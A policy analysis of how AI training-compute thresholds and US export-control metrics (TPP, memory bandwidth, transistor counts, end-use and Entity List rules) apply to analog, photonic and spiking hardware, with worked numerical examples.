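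The wording supports the company's position, and the purpose of the law supports the regulator's, though less clearly than in the photonic example. A photonic machine that performs every multiplication can train the same model as a GPU, but a network that keeps 95% of its inputs silent may be less capable than a conventional network of the same size. If so, 1.2 × 10^25 would overstate its abilities. Under 4E091, the higher number would probably have applied, because BIS counted the operations "required to perform all steps" whatever the hardware.

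The same dispute could matter in the United States for larger models. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the California and New York thresholds. At 5% activity, the total is 6 × 10^24, which is below both states' thresholds and the EU's.

### Training data from non-digital chips

Non-digital hardware may affect a model's training-compute total well before anyone uses it to train models. Most analog and photonic accelerators are designed to run trained models, which developers use to generate training data for new ones. If that data isn't public, the European Commission counts the forward passes that produced it toward the new model's total, including those for data the developer later discarded.

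A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 7.5 trillion tokens, and runs another model of the same size on photonic servers to write 5 trillion tokens of candidate text:

- Training: 6 × 200 billion × 7.5 trillion = 9 × 10^24
- Writing the data: 2 × 200 billion × 5 trillion = 2 × 10^24

The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the model exceeds the EU threshold only if the photonic operations count. California's law is less specific. It counts the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications", but doesn't mention generated data.

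BIS had a different rule in 4E091. If more than 10% of the training operations involved unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train that model. The Commission does not count the training of a "parent" model whose abilities the developer transfers to a new one.

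### Training a system that settles

Some proposed training methods don't consist of a list of operations at all. In *Equilibrium Propagation*, Scellier and Bengio (2017) describe one that suits circuits which settle into a stable state by themselves. In a network of adjustable resistors, it could work like this:

1. The user applies the input as voltages, and the circuit settles. The voltages at certain points are the answer.
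2. The user pushes those voltages slightly towards the correct answer, and the circuit settles again.
3. Each resistor changes a little, depending on how the voltages next to it differ between the two states.
4. The user repeats this with the next example.

The circuit does not carry out a separate backward pass, because the second settling spreads information about the error through the whole network. A digital computer simulating the circuit would have to recalculate the voltages until they stopped changing.

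A regulator could count this in several ways. One is to count a MAC for each weight each time the circuit settles, plus about four operations to update the weight, which gives eight operations per weight for each token. Another is to count what a digital simulation would need. If each settling took 100 rounds of calculation, that would be about 400 operations per weight. A developer could also claim that the circuit performs no operations, since it only obeys the laws of electricity. For 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens:

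| What counts | Operations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No operations | 0 | below every threshold |
| Same total as conventional training | 1.2 × 10^25 | above the EU threshold |
| One MAC per weight and settling, plus updates | 1.6 × 10^25 | above the EU threshold |
| Digital simulation | 8 × 10^26 | above every threshold |

The Commission's formulas describe networks trained by forward and backward passes. But its guidelines also say that a provider should include any compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and the circuit does this both times it settles. A count of zero is therefore hard to defend, although the guidelines don't provide another number. The compute needed to simulate the circuit is a poor substitute, because a more efficient program would lower the total even though the circuit hadn't changed.

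The second and third rows are both reasonable estimates of the work in such a run, and they are close enough to suggest that the choice between them would rarely matter. A developer who wanted certainty could ask the Commission's AI Office, which encourages informal contact during training.

### How large non-digital training has become

No published training run on analog or photonic hardware is known to have come near these thresholds. *Optical training of large-scale Transformers and deep neural networks with direct feedback alignment* (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the largest runs, a hybrid experiment that trained a language model with more than a billion parameters. An optical device multiplied the error by a large, fixed random matrix, and the researchers used the results to adjust the layers. Conventional electronics did the rest, including the forward pass.

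A model with a billion parameters would have to be trained on about 1,700 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Training it on the largest data set in the Commission's examples, which has 36 trillion tokens, would take 2.2 × 10^23 operations, about 2% of the threshold.

Circuits that learn without a digital processor are much smaller. *Machine learning without a processor* (Dillavou et al., 2024) describes a network of a few dozen self-adjusting electronic elements that learned simple tasks such as fitting a curve.

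### Arguments over thresholds and new hardware

Defenders of compute thresholds treat the number of operations as an indirect indicator of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using it as a first filter to find models that deserve closer study, partly because developers know it early and outsiders can check it. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance, citing evidence that more compute goes with better results when the model's design stays the same, but added that better measures might become available.

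Changing the hardware can also change the model's design. This weakens the evidence BIS relied on, because researchers established the link between compute and performance mostly on digital chips and conventional networks. A spiking network or a self-adjusting circuit might perform better or worse for the same number of operations.

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds as currently designed are likely to fail. This criticism applies equally to models trained on GPUs, but new hardware gives regulators another reason not to rely on one number.

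European lawmakers expected hardware to improve, so Recital 111 calls for adjusting the threshold to reflect "increased hardware efficiency", and Article 51 gives the Commission the power to change it. A more efficient digital chip doesn't alter the number of operations in a training run, but it makes 10^25 of them cheaper, so more developers pass the threshold. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year.

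That debate is about whether too many models exceed the threshold. Hardware that skips operations, or performs none that anyone can count, could cause the opposite problem by leaving a capable model below the threshold. Raising the threshold would make this more likely.

In the EU, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 floating-point operations. In doing so, it can consider the compute as "indicated by" the cost, time or energy of training, according to Springlex's *Annex XIII*, an unofficial copy of the criteria. None of these requires counting operations inside an analog array.

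California and New York have no equivalent in their definitions. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations isn't a "frontier model" in either state, however capable it is. By 1 January 2027, and each year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

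Counting training compute from a model's parameters and training tokens is simple and works in advance, even for non-digital hardware, but outsiders often can't check the count because many developers keep those numbers secret. Outsiders may be able to find out how many chips a company bought and how much electricity it used. With GPUs, they can use the published peak speed to turn that into a rough number of operations. With analog, photonic or spiking machines, the published speed may be wrong by a factor of ten or twenty.

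## Metrics that would apply to any kind of hardware

TPP fits analog, photonic and spiking chips badly because BIS built it around digital multipliers. There are several candidates for a single measure of all AI hardware, but most come from rules or proposals for digital chips. Among the policy papers of 2025 and 2026, *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) seems to be the only one that proposes a measure for spiking hardware, and there seems to be no comparable proposal for analog or photonic chips. Comments filed with BIS and the closed sessions of its technical advisory committee may contain other proposals.

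### What a metric has to do

A control metric has to meet four demands:

- It rises with the capability that worries the government, which here is training and running advanced AI models.
- An exporter can calculate it before shipping, and ideally before manufacture.
- A designer can't lower it much without also making the chip less useful.
- Companies and officials can apply it cheaply, without long tests or secret data.

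For a GPU, TPP meets the last three demands well but the first only partly, since it leaves out memory and links. For an analog array, it fails the second because the exporter has no rule for finding the bit length. The demands also conflict. A test on real AI tasks tracks capability better than a theoretical peak does, but it costs more and needs a finished chip.

### The lesson of 2006

For more than a decade, export officials rated computers by composite theoretical performance, which counted a 16-bit operation half as much as a 64-bit one. A processor that completed four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation therefore scored twice as high on 16-bit operations. By the early 2000s, cheap desktop processors had circuits that worked this way to handle sound and video.

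The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replaced the measure with adjusted peak performance. It explained that short operations had complicated the calculation and overstated the scientific capability of ordinary machines by up to a factor of two. The old formula also did not distinguish these machines from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and which the bureau considered more important for national security.

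Adjusted peak performance counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It is the peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. At a peak of 2 trillion operations per second, a vector machine scored 1.8 and a non-vector machine scored 0.6. The threshold was 0.75, so only the vector machine exceeded it.

The AI rules reverse this treatment of short numbers. A chip that performs 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but only 1 trillion 64-bit ones, has an adjusted peak performance of at most 0.9 and a TPP of 6,400. BIS has good reason for the change, because neural networks mostly don't need the long numbers that scientific simulations often do. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that Nvidia reduced the 64-bit performance of the H800, one of its chips for China. That would lower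 the chip's adjusted peak performance but not its TPP.

Two other decisions BIS made in 2006 are relevant to non-digital hardware. It based the 0.3 weighting on a rough comparison of how vector and other machines performed over a representative range of applications, so it was willing to give an architecture its own conversion factor based on measured results. To translate some old thresholds into the new unit, BIS took a known processor near each old limit, calculated its new score and rounded up. It could set a threshold for a new metric the same way, using a digital chip whose TPP is 4,800.

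The candidates for a new metric have very different origins:

| Candidate | Origin |
|---|---|
| Fixed factor in place of bit length | BIS rule for analog chips, dropped in 2023 |
| Operation rate × effective bits | implied by engineering practice, no published proposal |
| Speed on reference AI tasks | published proposal for AI chips in general |
| Memory bandwidth | existing BIS measure for digital memory and chips |
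| Transistor count and process node | existing BIS measure for foundries |
| Energy per output | published proposal for spiking hardware |
| Functional definition | bills aimed at digital AI chips |

### A fixed factor or effective bits

BIS could restore its 2022 factor of 8, which exporters could apply from a data sheet. Alternatively, it could multiply the operation rate by the effective number of bits the chip delivers.

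*On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* (Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues, 2026) analyses a photonic design whose speed is 2 × N × K × S × f, where N is the number of wavelengths, K the number of outputs from an optical router, S the number of ways each output splits, and f the number of updates per second. If N, K and S are all 16 and f is 32 billion, the projected speed is 262 TOPS. This speed has not been demonstrated, because the experiments drove only one weight modulator and one input modulator at a time. Measurements on designs of this type gave 3.5 to 4.5 effective bits.

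This design scores about 2,100 with the fixed factor and between 920 and 1,180 with effective bits. Only the first score is above 1,600, the lowest threshold in 3A090.

Designers can also exchange speed for precision, and the two measures treat that exchange differently. Morison and colleagues calculated the most efficient version of the design at three levels of precision:

| Effective bits | TOPS per watt | Score per watt with effective bits | Score per watt with a fixed 8 |
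|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 31 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 20 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 11 |

A company with a fixed power budget could try to stay below a threshold by moving from 2 bits to 4. This would cut the chip's score by 64% under the fixed factor and by 28% under effective bits. The 4-bit chip is slower, but it can run networks that the 2-bit chip is too noisy for. Effective bits are therefore harder to game in this design.

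They are also much harder to administer, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would first have to settle on a way to measure them. Even then, an exporter could submit a poorly calibrated chip that the buyer later recalibrates. BIS could address this by requiring the best available calibration and having an outside laboratory take the measurement. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), laboratories already test samples from shipments to China, so they could add a precision test. That wouldn't help a designer who needs a classification before making the chip.

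### Speed on reference tasks

In 2023 Gupta and Reddie urged BIS to base its thresholds on specific AI workloads. They suggested following MLPerf, a family of industry benchmarks that run standard networks on different machines, and requiring companies to submit competitive entries before getting an export licence. They also wanted BIS to update its thresholds every two years and reconsider its metrics every five.

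They argued that no single hardware figure suits every network. Image networks do a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data, whereas language models depend more on memory. One of their examples was the WSE-2, a wafer-sized chip from the US company Cerebras. It has 40 gigabytes of on-chip memory, compared with 40 megabytes on Nvidia's A100. They believed that companies could export it without a licence at the time, although it could outperform GPUs on some image networks.

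Gupta and Reddie were writing about digital accelerators, but the same kind of test would work for a current, a light beam or a spike:

1. BIS chooses a trained network, test data and a minimum accuracy.
2. A laboratory runs the network on the complete product, including its lasers, converters and control electronics.
3. If noise makes the answers too inaccurate, the maker may average repeated passes or adjust the network.
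4. The score is the number of results per second at the required accuracy.

The test doesn't require anyone to find a bit length or decide whether adding a weight is a multiplication. It would also end some misleading comparisons. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) attributes the very wide spread in reported photonic performance largely to inconsistent methods, including different workloads and assumptions about precision. *Metadevices that compute* (2026) adds that some published results cover only the chip, while others include the light source and electronics.

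Measured speed depends on software, so a company that wants a low score can submit a slow program, and the buyer can write a faster one. Gupta and Reddie's requirement for "competitive" entries would help only if officials knew how fast the chip should be. Gupta and Reddie also recommend checking what fraction of a chip's peak speed a program achieves, but for non-digital hardware the peak is the number in dispute.

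A foundry can't run the test on a chip it hasn't made yet, and the reference networks would go out of date. Standard networks would also put many spiking chips at a disadvantage. The test would be most practical as a second step for the few data-centre chips whose TPP is both disputed and close to a threshold.

### Memory bandwidth

Memory traffic is usually digital even when the multiplication isn't, so its bit length is clear. Memory traffic also matters for AI. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that a processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data.

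BIS already measures memory in two ways. Paragraph 3A090.c divides the bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory by the area of its package or stack, and it applies above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A 100 mm² stack that transfers 400 gigabytes per second scores 4. (CSIS gives 3.3 as the level above which the ban on sales to China applies to the whole country, because some weaker memory can still go there under strict conditions.)

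The January 2026 rule instead adds up all the traffic between a processor and its DRAM, the main type of working memory. In 2006, BIS rejected formulas based on memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a simple count of processors because each was hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. The 2026 rule has detailed notes on which connections count.

A bill introduced in April 2026, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), would make bandwidth sufficient on its own. It would cover a data-centre chip with at least one digital processing unit if the chip had any of these:

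- DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second
- link bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second
- a combined total of 1,700 gigabytes per second.

A chip with 1,000 for memory and 800 for links would qualify because the two add up to 1,800. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, used the same numbers. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, the bill would have covered Nvidia's H20.

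These thresholds would miss much of the hardware that computes inside its memory. When a GPU writes text for one user with a model of 10 billion 8-bit weights, it reads 10 gigabytes for each word fragment, so writing 140 fragments per second requires a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second. An analog chip that held all the weights in its arrays would need almost none of that bandwidth. Some digital chips have the same advantage. Kashif and colleagues report that each IBM NorthPole card has a memory bandwidth of 13,000 gigabytes per second, but this memory is on the chip and isn't DRAM.

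Photonic chips that constantly receive new weights are at the other extreme. The 262-TOPS design has 272 modulators, each taking 32 billion numbers per second. At 4 bits per number, that is 4,350 gigabytes per second. If a third of that data came from DRAM, the chip would exceed the Senate bill's threshold.

BIS could add on-chip memory bandwidth to the total. That would work for NorthPole but not for an analog array, which reads a weight and multiplies by it in a single operation. Bandwidth is therefore a useful additional test, but it can't replace a measure of computation.

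### Transistor count and process node

The January 2025 foundry rule uses transistor count instead of performance. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a foundry can estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process fits into a square millimetre. A 200 mm² die on a process that fits 100 million per square millimetre has about 20 billion transistors, below the general limit of 30 billion. If the estimate is over the limit, the foundry can make a closer one from the design file.

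For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. An earlier warning sign for foundries was the combination of high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. CSET's *A Growing Yard* points out that this worked poorly for CPUs, which rarely contain such memory.

A transistor count is easy to calculate and hard to falsify, since the foundry knows the chip's area and manufacturing process. But it is a poor measure of non-digital computation. A digital multiplier for 8-bit numbers takes well over a thousand transistors, while an analog memory cell can do a similar job with one or a few.

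Counting optical components instead would not solve the problem. The 262-TOPS design performs 4,096 multiplications per update with its 272 modulators, or 15 per modulator. If N, K and S were all 32, it would perform 32,768 with 1,056 modulators, or 31 per modulator.

The process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, has a similar weakness. CSIS's *Controlling Light* describes Chinese reports that the president of the photonics company Sintone expects China to make photonic chips domestically because they don't require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which export controls keep out of China.

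BIS can reply that it uses transistor counts only to decide when a foundry should be suspicious. For non-digital designs, it could tell foundries to look for large arrays of modulators or analog memory cells, but someone would still have to work out what those arrays can do.

### Energy and power

Kashif and colleagues want regulators to require makers of accelerators for local devices to publish the energy each chip uses to produce one output on a standard benchmark. This equals average power × time ÷ number of outputs. They cite about 0.0025 millijoules for Intel's Loihi 2 to classify a handwritten digit, and 10 to 30 millijoules for GPUs at similar accuracy.

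They propose this metric as a disclosure and don't suggest an export threshold. It would make a poor threshold by itself because it measures efficiency, not speed. Loihi 2 uses thousands of times less energy than a GPU on the digit task, but its TPP is only about 5. A control on the most efficient chips could therefore restrict a chip in a hearing aid but not the chips in a supercomputer.

Their main comparison also shows how easily such figures can mislead. NorthPole produced 42.2 word fragments per second per watt and Nvidia's H100 0.58, a ratio of about 73. But the NorthPole system was handling 28 requests at once and the H100 only one. A GPU serving one request spends most of its time fetching weights that it could reuse for other requests. If the H100 had also handled 28 requests, with its speed rising in proportion and its power use unchanged, the ratio would have been 2.6. The two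 machines also used different number formats.

NorthPole uses ordinary multipliers and has a TPP of 1,600, although Kashif and colleagues present it as evidence that event-driven chips can escape compute thresholds.

Total power is easier to measure, and the January 2026 rule already requires exporters to state a chip's peak power at its maximum TPP, though it sets no limit on power. A limit would favour the hardware that most needs a new metric, because a photonic chip that did the same work as a GPU on half the power would get half the score. Officials would also have to decide which parts of a system to count. Morison and colleagues mention a lack of agreement on this for photonic systems, and *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) concentrates on the power and area that converters add.

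Energy per output is more informative about a whole data centre, where the electricity supply limits the number of chips. A centre with 10 megawatts for its accelerators could produce 10 million word fragments per second at one joule each, whatever the hardware. An inspector could check the power with a meter.

Kashif and colleagues also propose a weight-change ratio, the share of a chip's connections that its learning circuits change over a given period. If 2,000 of a million connections change, the ratio is 0.002. They intend it to reveal unexpected learning or tampering, but it could also help officials apply 4A004, which defines a neural computer partly by its ability to change its own weights.

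### Definitions that regulators can update

Legislators can also describe what the hardware does and leave the numbers to officials. The AI OVERWATCH Act would cover products "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those in 3A090 or 4A090. Unlike the bill's numerical thresholds, this phrase doesn't require a digital processing unit, so it could cover a wholly analog or photonic chip that did the work of a controlled GPU.

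BIS could change the bill's technical parameters starting two years after the government submitted an AI strategy to Congress, but only after consulting Congress and winning a majority vote in a committee of several agencies. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the bill to the annual defence act. The bill isn't yet law, and the final text could differ from the April version. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China had already objected in July.

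The U.S. House of Representatives' *SCALE Act* (2026), a discussion draft, would let the Commerce Secretary designate any other item as "AI hardware" by regulation. The Secretary would also set an annual performance ceiling for exports to China. The ceiling could be no higher than 110% of the performance of the best chip that Chinese companies both design and make at home in large enough numbers to meet a quarter of the demand from China and the other restricted countries.

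If that best chip were photonic, a generous count of its performance would loosen the controls. Suppose it performed 1,500 trillion operations per second. If these were counted as 4-bit operations, its TPP would be 6,000 and the ceiling could be at most 6,600. If they were counted as 8-bit operations, its TPP would be 12,000 and the ceiling could be as high as 13,200. US companies might then be able to sell China digital chips twice as powerful as under the 4-bit count.

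It is hard to redesign a chip to avoid a functional definition, but an exporter can't calculate whether a product is "functionally equivalent". An analog accelerator might run one network as well as a GPU but be unable to train any. BIS could make the phrase workable by publishing examples and classifying doubtful chips in advance. It could also consider several measures together. An amendment filed in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have officials assess Chinese AI chips on more than ten points, including speed at each relevant precision, memory, links, energy efficiency, transistor count and process node.

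### Two chips on three metrics

A hypothetical photonic chip performs 600 trillion operations per second with 4 effective bits. A digital chip performs 400 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Both normally achieve half their peak speed.

The first reference task is an image network that needs 8 billion operations per picture and tolerates noise. The second is a language model that needs 20 billion operations per word fragment. To be accurate enough on the language task, the photonic chip has to average four passes, which cuts its speed to a quarter. Both chips serve enough users at once that memory doesn't limit them.

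| Metric | Photonic chip | Digital chip | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation rate × 8 | 4,800 | 3,200 | photonic |
| Operation rate × effective bits (8 for the digital chip) | 2,400 | 3,200 | digital |
| Images per second | 37,500 | 25,000 | photonic |
| Word fragments per second | 3,750 | 10,000 | digital |

Scores based on the fixed factor match the results on the image task but are too high for the photonic chip on language. Effective bits rank the chips correctly for language but make the gap between them look too small. By that measure, the photonic chip scores three quarters as high as the digital one, but it runs the language task at three eighths of the speed.

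BIS could test a few representative photonic chips, publish a factor for the technology, and let exporters multiply a chip's operation rate by it. This would combine the low cost of a fixed factor with evidence from real tasks, much as BIS did with the weights of 0.9 and 0.3 in 2006. In this example, the factor would be 8 based on the image task, because the photonic chip is 1.5 times as fast as a digital chip that scores 3,200, and 2 based on the language task.

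The photonic chip would therefore score 4,800 or 1,200 depending on which tasks were chosen. If BIS is mainly worried about large language models, the lower factor is the better starting point, though it would have to rise as designers reduced the noise. Such a factor would still require an agreed count of operations, so it would help more with photonic and analog chips than with spiking ones.

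## End-use and end-user controls on hardware outside the definitions

A chip outside 3A090 can still need an export licence because of who is buying it or what they plan to do with it. The rules on buyers and uses are in part 744 of the EAR. Most of them don't require a TPP calculation, so they can apply to analog, photonic and spiking hardware that 3A090 doesn't cover.

Suppose a US company sells an analog accelerator for data centres that performs 400 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 3,200. Every die in it has planar transistors, so its performance density is undefined. The accelerator is therefore probably outside 3A090 and under the less restrictive 3A991.p, which would let the company ship it to most customers in China without a licence. The table below shows when other rules would require a licence for China. Several of these rules also apply to other countries.

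| Rule | Trigger | Items | What the exporter must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List, § 744.11 | a listed organisation takes part in the transaction | whatever the entry specifies, often everything under the EAR | nothing about the purpose |
| Military, § 744.21 | a military use or user | a set of items that includes 3A991 | that the item is at least partly for that use or user |
| Military intelligence, § 744.22 | a military-intelligence use or user | everything under the EAR | the same |
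| Supercomputers, § 744.23 | a supercomputer, or parts for one | chips and computers in certain entries, including 3A991 and 4A004 | that the item is going there |
| Advanced chips, § 744.23 | chip development or production at a plant that makes advanced chips | everything under the EAR | that the item will serve this purpose |
| US persons, § 744.6 | support for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence | services, and items outside the EAR | that the support may help |
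| BIS notice | BIS tells a company that it needs a licence | whatever the notice names | what the notice states |

Under the EAR, "knowledge" of a circumstance includes awareness of a high probability that it exists or will occur. Officials can infer that awareness when a company disregards facts it already has or avoids learning more. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns exporters that they may not "self-blind" to escape a licence requirement.

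### The Entity List

According to BIS's *Entity List* page, the agency first published the list in February 1997 to name organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. BIS has since widened the grounds to include other activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides whom to add.

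Under BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities*, the committee needs "specific and articulable facts" that give it reasonable cause to believe an organisation has taken part in such activities or poses a significant risk of doing so. It doesn't need to show that the organisation broke the law.

Each Entity List entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. The requirement applies if the listed organisation is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. If the entry covers all items subject to the EAR, an exporter needs a licence for a single analog accelerator, just as it would for a GPU. BIS can also list an address without naming anyone, for example when several listed companies use it.

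In September 2025 BIS extended the end-user controls to companies at least 50% owned by listed organisations, but it suspended that rule in November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed laboratory can buy the accelerator unless another rule applies. BIS can still require a licence by notice if it sees an unacceptable risk that the subsidiary is acting as a front.

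It is uncertain whether BIS has listed any company or institute for developing photonic or neuromorphic processors. Its best-known listings of AI chip designers concern digital hardware, such as those of the Chinese GPU companies Biren and Moore Threads, which it added in October 2023 on the grounds that they were developing advanced computing chips. BIS could list a photonic company on the same grounds without working out the bit length of its chips. A developer could also be on the list for unrelated work or under another name, so an exporter has to search for the organisation and its aliases instead of the technology.

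### Military buyers and notices from BIS

For China, § 744.21 covers only the items listed in a supplement to part 744. BIS's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) lengthened that supplement and extended the rule to cover Chinese military users as well as military uses in China. The supplement now includes 3A991, so the rule covers the analog accelerator. A passive glass plate classified as EAR99 is not covered, but it would need a licence for a military user in Russia or Belarus, where the rule covers every item subject to the EAR.

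BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* defines a military use as building an item into military equipment, or using it to support the development, production, operation or repair of such equipment. Military users include the armed forces, the national police and anyone whose "actions or functions are intended to support" military uses. BIS's list of military users is not exhaustive, so an exporter can't assume an unlisted buyer is civilian. BIS reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial.

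BIS can also tell a company directly that it needs a licence. If it does so orally, it must follow up in writing within two working days. A notice can cover any item, including an EAR99 one, and BIS needs only to find an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in a restricted use.

A notice of this kind has covered a chip outside 3A090. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to get a licence to sell the H20 to China, because of the risk that Chinese buyers would use it in a supercomputer. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, and its performance density is also too low for the entry. The notice also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth.

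BIS could name the analog accelerator in a notice in the same way, without determining its TPP. But a notice to one company doesn't bind a competitor with a similar product. BIS also has to learn about the product first, which may take longer for a start-up's analog chip than for an Nvidia chip.

### A supercomputer defined by 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic

BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence for chips in 3A991 if the exporter knows they are going into a supercomputer in China. No licence exception applies. This rule appears well suited to hardware outside 3A090, because the chip doesn't have to reach a minimum total processing performance (TPP).

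But the system does have to meet a performance threshold. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system with a maximum theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (for example, a floor area of 6,400 square feet and a height of 6.5 feet). A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second.

An Nvidia H100 performs up to 67 trillion operations per second at either length, so 1,500 of them exceed the 64-bit threshold. Now suppose a Chinese company installs 10,000 of the analog accelerators in servers with 2,500 ordinary CPUs, each of which performs 5 trillion 64-bit or 10 trillion 32-bit operations per second:

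| System | 8-bit operations per second | Petaflops at 64 bits | Petaflops at 32 bits | Supercomputer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 H100s | 3.0 million trillion | 100.5 | 100.5 | yes |
| 10,000 analog accelerators and 2,500 CPUs | 4.0 million trillion | 12.5 | 25 | no |

The analog system performs a third more 8-bit operations than the GPU system, but only its CPUs count towards the definition, and they fall far short of the threshold. BIS wrote the definition with scientific and engineering simulations in mind, which use high-precision numbers.

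An official could argue that the analog arrays have a 32-bit capacity, because digital circuits can combine several short multiplications into a long one. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits. If the circuits split those bits into three 8-bit parts, one long multiplication takes 3 × 3 = 9 short ones.

The arrays perform 4 million trillion short operations per second. Dividing by 9 gives 444 petaflops, which is above the 32-bit threshold of 200. If noise limits the arrays to 4 reliable bits, each number needs six parts and each multiplication 36 steps, so the capacity falls to 111 petaflops, below the threshold. The result therefore depends on bit length, which is also disputed under 3A090, although this rule was supposed to work without it.

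The exporter has the better argument, because the accelerator doesn't offer 32-bit arithmetic. By the official's reasoning, every 8-bit digital chip would have a 32-bit capacity too.

The result changes if the buyer connects the analog accelerators to 1,500 H100s in one system. The GPUs alone make that system a supercomputer, so an exporter who knows about the plan needs a licence for the analog chips. BIS would normally presume denial for a Chinese buyer, but it reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made product that doesn't need a licence performs the same function. The exporter could point to a comparable Chinese accelerator.

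The other parts of § 744.23 add little for this hardware. One covers any item under the EAR that helps develop or produce chips at a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, so it would apply if such a plant bought the accelerator to inspect its wafers. Another covers sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but only of chips and equipment that 3A090 and related entries already control. The November 2026 limit on computing power for Chinese companies also covers only those items.

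### Training for Chinese companies and help from US persons

In its May 2025 policy statement, BIS described three activities that may need a licence:

- supplying chips to a cloud provider that will train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo
- transferring chips that a cloud provider already has to someone who will do this
- support by a US person for such training.

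BIS describes training as feeding a model large quantities of data and using optimisation algorithms to improve it. This description includes no minimum number of operations, so nobody has to decide how to count an analog multiplication.

The statement's examples of advanced chips all come from 3A090 and related entries. But it also refers to "commodities subject to the EAR", and the military-intelligence rule behind it covers every such item. An analog accelerator could therefore fall within its scope.

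The knowledge requirement is a larger obstacle. The law firm Crowell & Moring summarises the trigger as knowing that the model is for companies from China, Russia or another embargoed country. BIS's text also requires the exporter to know that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under that wording, knowing that a Chinese company will train a shopping assistant isn't enough to trigger the control.

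The three activities also concern only training, although many analog accelerators are designed just for inference (running trained models). A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* notes that BIS also warned about using US chips for inference. It adds that BIS's guidance is not an official rule. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that the guidance still affects what officials expect a careful company to check. BIS also said it might put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if the company broke no rule.

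The limits on US persons also apply to hardware outside US jurisdiction. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* prohibits them from knowingly supporting Chinese military intelligence without a licence, whether by shipping foreign goods, financing a sale or doing work for it. An American engineer who tuned a Chinese photonic processor for a military-intelligence agency would need a licence even if the processor contained nothing American.

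A separate part of § 744.6 restricts help for Chinese plants that make advanced chips. Whether a chip counts as advanced depends mainly on how it is manufactured. Logic chips count if they use non-planar transistors or a node of 16/14 nanometres or below. This part does not cover an engineer who helps a plant that makes only planar photonic chips on an older process.

### One accelerator and three buyers

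If a Chinese laboratory is on the Entity List and its entry covers all items subject to the EAR, the US company needs a licence to export even one accelerator to it. The company has to find out whether the laboratory is a party to the sale, even when a distributor places the order. The laboratory's intended use matters only when BIS decides whether to grant the licence.

The second order, for 10,000 accelerators, comes from an unlisted Chinese cloud company that trains large language models. Training large models doesn't by itself trigger a licence requirement. The exporter needs a licence if it knows that the company is a military user, that the models are for military intelligence, or that the accelerators will join a system that meets the supercomputer definition. If the exporter has asked reasonable questions and found none of these, it can probably ship the order without a licence, which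 it couldn't do if the same company ordered 10,000 H100s.

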